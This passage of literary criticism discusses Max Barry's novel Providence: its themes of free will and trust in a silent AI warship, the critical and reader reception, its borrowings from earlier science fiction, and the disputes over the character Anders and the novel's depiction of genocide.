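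Barrett makes a related complaint that the ending anthropomorphises the ship after hundreds of pages of warnings against doing so. Barry's statement that the ship's nature remains open is a better defence than replying that Barrett, like the characters, is reading feelings into the ship. That reply could be used to dismiss any evidence that the ship had feelings, including good evidence. Even if the ship's nature is left open, though, readers will naturally want to know why it returns at the end.

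### Whether the crew choose anything

Farnsworth calls the crew's predictability "a bad sign for free will". Prediction alone isn't much of a threat, since a friend who can guess what you'll order in a restaurant hasn't made you order it. The worry is greater when the predictor also arranges the situation, as the AI does if it chose these four because it knew how they would react. They would still be acting on their own wishes, but the AI would have selected them for those wishes to serve its own purposes. In the novel's genetic explanation for the war, the manipulator is instead human genes, and people are their "throwaway survival machines", in a line Shelf Awareness quotes.

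Barry told The Nerd Daily that his work on persuasion left him fascinated by the idea that people may have less free will than they suppose. He answers this doubt in *We Care a Lot*, a blog post from October 2022. He argues that a football match has no value in itself but becomes important because people care about it, and that nobody can stop a person caring about something. He calls this a major background theme of *Providence* that he has never seen anyone notice.

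The theme is easier to see once Barry has pointed it out. Service spends a fortune trying to make people on Earth care about the war, and Beanfield has to fake her cheerfulness to help. Barry remarks in the post that people can be persuaded to act as if they care, which isn't the same as caring. But caring doesn't refute Farnsworth, because an AI that could predict what the four crew members would do might also have predicted whom they would care about, and relied on it.

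### Providence and the company behind it

The novel's epigraph connects its title to an older argument for obedience. It comes from the end of a chapter about work in a treatise that John Flavel published in 1678. In Grace Gems' modernised text of *The Mystery of Providence*, Flavel tells readers to be satisfied with the "station and employment" God has given them and not to wish for another. The reason he gives, which is also in the epigraph, is that "Providence is wiser than you".

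Gilly's "It's smarter than you are" is nearly the same sentence. The word "station" also fits, since the crew's only duty in battle is to go to their stations. Flavel describes a child whose parents plan on one trade and then another, so that the child swings about like a compass needle before settling in the work that Providence intended. Gilly thinks of the selection software in much the same way when he tells himself that he is not on the ship by accident.

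But Flavel trusted Providence because he believed that God was good and was acting for the believer's benefit. Gilly lacks that reason to trust the ship, since nobody has told the crew that it is acting for theirs. Flavel's faith also didn't depend on results. He describes a ship's surgeon who tried to kill himself in 1673, survived against all expectation and turned to Christ, and he counts the whole episode as the work of Providence. A believer can reason that way about God, but if Gilly did so about a warship, no malfunction could change his mind.

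Surplex takes God's place in Flavel's argument. Barrett likens the AI-run corporations that control Earth to gods. In his blog post *The Ship With No Name*, Barry treats the ship, the fleet and the company as one entity, and he extends the idea to the salamanders and maybe to humans. The crew are individuals, but they are also "cogs in the wheel of a military war machine", and a ship or a salamander might see no practical difference between one person and another. For the crew, trusting the ship therefore amounts to trusting Surplex. The company vouches for the ship, the ship's victories sell the company's next ship, and nobody independent checks either.

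Barry's worries about real AI are also mostly about its owners. In April 2021, he wrote that he was "pretty sure that A.I. will kill us all". He had just read *Rationality* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. The book had persuaded him that self-awareness would not simply emerge from a roomful of computers and that people would have to build a superintelligence piece by difficult piece. This fits awkwardly with his novel about software that wrote itself. His pessimism came from a comparison with climate change, where he thought the main achievement so far had been to make companies want to look as if they cared. He expected them to do no better when a windfall came with the risk of a runaway AI.

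He returned to the subject in March 2023, in a post about the killer robots of the Terminator films. "I'm not afraid of AI," he wrote. "But I'm afraid of your AI." He predicted that humans would not get to unite against the machines. Instead, rich people, companies and political parties would each have their own Terminators and use them to take money and power from people who had no Terminators.

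In his July post *Everyone Except Me is Wrong About AI*, Barry (2023) dismissed chatbots as imitators that sounded plausible without knowing what they were talking about. That judgment of the chatbots of the time has dated badly, but his other arguments have lasted better. He denied that there is any line a machine must cross to count as a mind, and suggested that people would learn more by asking how machine-like they already are. He also called the alignment problem, getting an AI to do what people want without disastrous side effects, only "a good first step". Solving it doesn't help if some of those people want something terrible, or just want to keep their jobs at a company that does. By that reasoning, even a crew that understood the ship perfectly would still have reason to worry about Surplex.

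## How critics and readers received the novel

Most critics enjoyed *Providence*, and a few disliked it strongly. Publishers Weekly gave it a starred review and called it a "terrific sci-fi thriller", according to Barry's literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit (2020). Library Journal recommended it to general science-fiction readers. The science-fiction trade magazine Locus ran two favourable reviews, in which Mond found the novel "terrifically entertaining" and Di Filippo praised its battles and gadgets.

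Other reviewers had reservations. Orthofer gave the novel a B at the Complete Review and called it "solid enough pass-time reading". James Lovegrove wrote in the Financial Times that it was "smart and fun but it's no classic". ArtsHub gave it two stars out of five, but said it could do very well as a "guns-a-blazing space opera". The reviewer for Fantasy Literature liked only one character, Gilly, and doubted she would remember much of the book in a year. Barrett, who had admired Barry's work for nearly two decades, told readers of Strange Horizons to skip it.

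None of the complaints appear on Barry's own *Reviews & Praise* page, which quotes more than thirty favourable notices. The Financial Times extract ends at "Smart and fun", omitting the "but" that follows, and the Kirkus extract leaves out the magazine's remark that the plot is derivative. Such selection is normal for an author's website, but it makes the page a poor guide to what critics thought overall. Barry is franker on his blog, where he cheerfully describes a three-star review by someone who kept listening to the audiobook only because he liked the narrator, Brittany Pressley.

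Readers have been kinder than the harshest critics. In June 2026, *Providence* averaged 3.85 out of 5 from 6,984 ratings on Barry's Goodreads page. In January, about 69% of its Goodreads ratings were four or five stars and fewer than 6% were one or two. Of Barry's seven novels, only *Lexicon* and *Syrup* have higher averages, although the differences are small and *Lexicon* has almost six times as many ratings. Some of the disappointed readers were Barry's fans, including one who had read all his books and thought that "anyone might have written this".

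### Whether the borrowings are fresh

Reviewers repeatedly compared the novel to the same four works. In Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*, infantry fight bug-like aliens. In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*, a boy who thinks he is playing training games commands a real fleet that wipes out an alien species. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a ship's computer turns on its crew, and in *Alien*, a company treats its crew as expendable. Kirkus Reviews (2019) named all four and called the plot and technology "lightly derivative", but its reviewer was happy that Barry was at least "pinching all the cool stuff".

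Jeff Ayers was more generous in his Associated Press review, carried by Sentinel Colorado, writing that Barry had taken a story "done countless times before" and made it seem original. Mond, who had seen Barry speak on panels at a Melbourne convention in 2004, was sure the echoes were deliberate. He thought Barry's empathy for his characters set the book apart from most of the older fiction it draws on. Di Filippo also heard echoes of the television comedy *Red Dwarf* and of two novels about astronauts who break down mentally in space, Barry Malzberg's *Galaxies* and Michael Moorcock's *The Black Corridor*.

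Barrett thought the rogue-ship plot was so worn that it had "almost been perfectly flattened into two dimensions". The Strange Horizons review also found the novel's future dated. Barry calls Mumbai "Bombay", a name the city officially dropped in the 1990s, and the ships have North American names although the whole planet is supposed to be fighting.

Barry does borrow from earlier science fiction, but he changes two of the borrowed elements a good deal. The computer in *2001* talks, so its crew can argue with it, whereas Barry's ship is silent. He also nearly reverses *Ender's Game*. Card's hero thinks his real battles are a game, while Barry's crew think they are fighting when their part in the battle is closer to play. Barry told The Nerd Daily that he admired Card's novel and that as a child he was obsessed with *The Last Starfighter*, a film about a boy whose skill at an arcade game gets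 him recruited for a space war. He changes the aliens much less. Like those in the *Alien* films, they live in a hive, attack in swarms and hold a captive behind resin.

### Whether the last third drops the AI

Many readers missed the ship in the last third of the book. Barrett called what remained a "shooty-kill action-thriller" so generic that it was hard to concentrate on. A reader on Goodreads, tired of aliens pouring out of holes, said it was like "reading an anime". Others thought the book improved here. Diana Iozzia praised a "phenomenal third act" and liked Gilly's talks with the salamander best. Fantasy Literature's reviewer found the last third exciting, though the novel as a whole "felt meaningless and hopeless" to her.

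ArtsHub's reviewer had almost the opposite complaint to Barrett's. The reviewer found the early space battles boring, with the crew calling out laser batteries and pulse timings as if in a video game, and thought the encounters on the planet were interesting but relied too much on coincidence.

Two critics argued that the action continues the book's earlier concerns. Di Filippo wrote that the relationships Barry sets up aboard the ship "reliably contour the climax". In Book and Film Globe, Farnsworth thought the questions about free will were still there, "hidden behind the mayhem". His case for seeing the fighting as part of the AI story depends on his view that the AI planned for the crew to behave as they did.

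Barry's account of his aim justifies the novel's structure, though not every battle. He told Publishers Weekly in *Machines vs Monsters* that he was curious about people "who expect to be safe and are suddenly called upon to risk their lives", and to write about that he had to take the ship away. But his British publisher's blurb promised a rogue ship, and readers who bought the book for that could reasonably be disappointed when the ship left.

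### Whether Barry excuses Anders

Anders, the weapons officer, annoyed several reviewers, but Barrett's objection was moral. Anders toys with women cadets during training and injures one of them. He finds Jackson, his captain, sexually exciting when she is angry, and later he exposes himself to unwilling shipmates. Barrett expected Barry to treat him as a villain, or at least as a problem for the others to solve. Instead, Anders becomes a hero without changing, and a huge gun seems to cure him. One of the two women in the crew is "thrilled to see him with it" and thinks he looks complete for the first time. Barrett took the lesson to be that the world needs "dangerously unstable man-babies" because they are good at killing aliens.

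Mond saw the same behaviour differently, writing that flashbacks to the characters' pasts "explain, rather than justify" their flaws. Fantasy Literature's reviewer wrote that the explanation of why Anders was aboard came about 70% of the way through, too late for her to care.

Barry discussed how he wrote Anders in a book-club kit from his publisher, part of which is online as Issuu's *How would your friends describe you?* He said Anders can be "slightly insane" and make no sense when the other characters see him, but everything he does in his own chapters has to be "completely reasonable in his own eyes". Barry wanted readers to revise their opinion of each character as the point of view changed.

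This is a good answer to anyone who objects to the ugly thoughts themselves, since a writer can show how a man like Anders thinks without approving of him. But it doesn't answer Barrett's complaint about the plot. A woman who has had to live with Anders admires him with his gun, and the others survive because of him. Barry may have meant only that a bad man can be useful in a fight. That would be clearer if somebody on the planet had remembered what Anders was like on the ship.

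### The killing of a species

The most serious dispute is about the war. Barrett starts from the novel's genetic explanation for it, in which one side tells the other "That's why we kill you" and "That's why you kill us." Barrett expected somebody to challenge or at least complicate this explanation, but nobody did.

In Barrett's view, this logic leads to genocide, which the characters carry out gleefully. Barrett granted that heroes kill aliens in plenty of science fiction, but rarely after the author has identified some of them as civilians and infants. The Strange Horizons review argued that the story excuses the killing on the grounds that people are not responsible for what their genes make them do, that the young will grow up into enemies, and that the salamanders would do the same to humans. Barrett found these excuses so alarming because people have used versions of them to justify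 real massacres.

Many others read the novel as an attack on war and the people who sell it. Mond called the use of the crew as publicity "a masterclass in cynicism", and found it more chilling because the fleet's task is to wipe out a species. Orthofer thought Barry deliberately made the routine slaughter "eerily unsettling", and it reminded him of the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. ArtsHub's reviewer inferred that humanity had not tried hard enough to find common ground before going to war. On Barry's praise page, the novelist Annalee Newitz calls the novel a parable about "the deeply human urge to destroy everything we don't understand".

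The text supports both readings, but mostly in different places. The satire is strongest in the first half, in the launch ceremony, the clips and the company profiting from fear. Barrett's evidence comes largely from the planet, where there is less satire and the humans are fighting for their lives. The satire doesn't show whether Barry accepts the extermination, because a writer can mock how a government sells a war and still think the war has to be fought.

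Readers on Goodreads disagreed about the killing of the aliens, which some enjoyed even if Barry meant it to appal them. One was bothered that a character mentions genocide and nobody seems to care, and she began to root for the alien salamanders. Another liked that the aliens were the "so-different-we-need-to-destroy-them-all" kind, and raised his rating to five stars on a second reading. A third recognised the satire but thought *Starship Troopers* had done it better.

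Barry has answered the moral question several times, though in publicity for the book and not in reply to Barrett. He gave his fullest answer to Publishers Weekly, saying that the struggle for survival is real but "says nothing about who we are and what we value". In the book-club kit, he described life, from the viewpoint of a whole species, as "nothing but constant war", with genes fighting over the human genome and humans fighting as the vehicles those genes built. He also called war a necessary evil that is always unjust, and told The Nerd Daily that he had made the salamanders "more like a force of nature" because purely evil aliens would leave no room for moral debate.

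The first answer is philosophically sound. An account of why two species fight doesn't show that either is right to fight, and people can value things that don't benefit their genes. But in the novel, the crew seem to care only about one another. If caring is what makes people more than survival machines, the obvious test is whether the crew care at all about a young salamander, and by Barrett's account they don't.

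"Necessary evil" has a different weakness, because Barry has to show that the war is necessary. The salamanders kill everyone aboard the *Coral Beach* and will certainly kill the crew if they can. But Orthofer points out that they are no imminent threat to Earth, and the ships travel into deep space to find them. Self-defence may justify the battle on the planet, but it is much harder to justify a campaign to kill every salamander anywhere on those grounds. Comparing the salamanders to a force of nature doesn't help much either, because Gilly manages to hold a conversation with one, which suggests that they can be wronged in a way a flood can't.

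Barrett's review overstates one point when it says the narrative never questions the killing. Orthofer mentions characters who doubt the mission, and someone uses the word "genocide". Barry's remarks also make clear that he doesn't think biology excuses anything. Still, the doubts seem to have no effect. At the end of *Ender's Game*, the boy learns what he has done, is horrified and tries to make amends. No reviewer of *Providence* describes a similar reckoning, and without one, Barry's view that war is always unjust is much clearer in his interviews than in the novel's ending.

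### A book launch in a pandemic

Barry could not promote *Providence* to readers in person because bookshops had cancelled their events during the pandemic. New Zealand had just closed every bookshop, including those online. Two days before publication, he wrote a mock guide on his blog to promoting a book during a global pandemic. He advised authors to play up any theme that suited the times, such as isolation or being shut in a confined space with people who are always around, both of which *Providence* happened to include.

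Barry's other suggestion was to build an online game by working sixteen-hour days for two weeks, which is how he made the battle simulator. The MetaFilter player whose second attempt changed little also reported that the battle went badly and that characters and ideas from the novel started appearing in it. There seemed to be two possible endings. Players had about as much influence over the battle as the novel's crew does, whether or not Barry intended the parallel.

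On publication day, Barry wrote that he at least liked how this crisis put all of humanity on the same side: "We get to face this one as a species." People in his novel also face a threat as a species, and some of them profit greatly from it.

### Prizes, adaptation and later influence

*Providence* won no major prize. Reviewers and editors at *Locus* magazine chose it from more than 900 titles of all lengths for their 2020 recommended reading list (Locus, 2021). Readers then voted for the Locus Awards, and it missed the top ten for best science-fiction novel (Science Fiction Awards Database, *Locus Awards 2021*). The thriller writer David Putnam had said on Goodreads that it deserved at least a Hugo nomination, but it didn't get one.

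*Providence* did no better at home in Australia, where it was not among the six novels shortlisted for the country's main speculative-fiction prize in Locus' *2020 Aurealis Awards Finalists* (2021). Locus' *2021 Aurealis Awards Shortlist* (2022) includes Barry's next book, *The 22 Murders of Madison May*. Variety's *Orion Television to Develop '22 Murders Of Madison May'* reported that Orion had bought the rights to that book and hired two showrunners. Nobody seems to have announced a film or television version of *Providence*.

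There appears to be little or no scholarship on the novel, and it has not become a stock example in arguments about AI or autonomous weapons, as *2001* and *The Terminator* have, though it might have been a useful one. When Barry's British publisher bought the book, Books+Publishing's *Hachette acquires new Max Barry novel* quoted its editor Oliver Johnson as saying that it was about what it means to give up autonomy to "algorithms we barely understand". A few readers have since made the connection to AI. One on BookWyrm, a social network for readers, thought the novel's treatment of AI and public relations perfectly suited to the surge in AI use of 2022 and 2023. The podcast Hugonauts was less impressed, saying that the book "probably tries to do too much" but was short and often fun.
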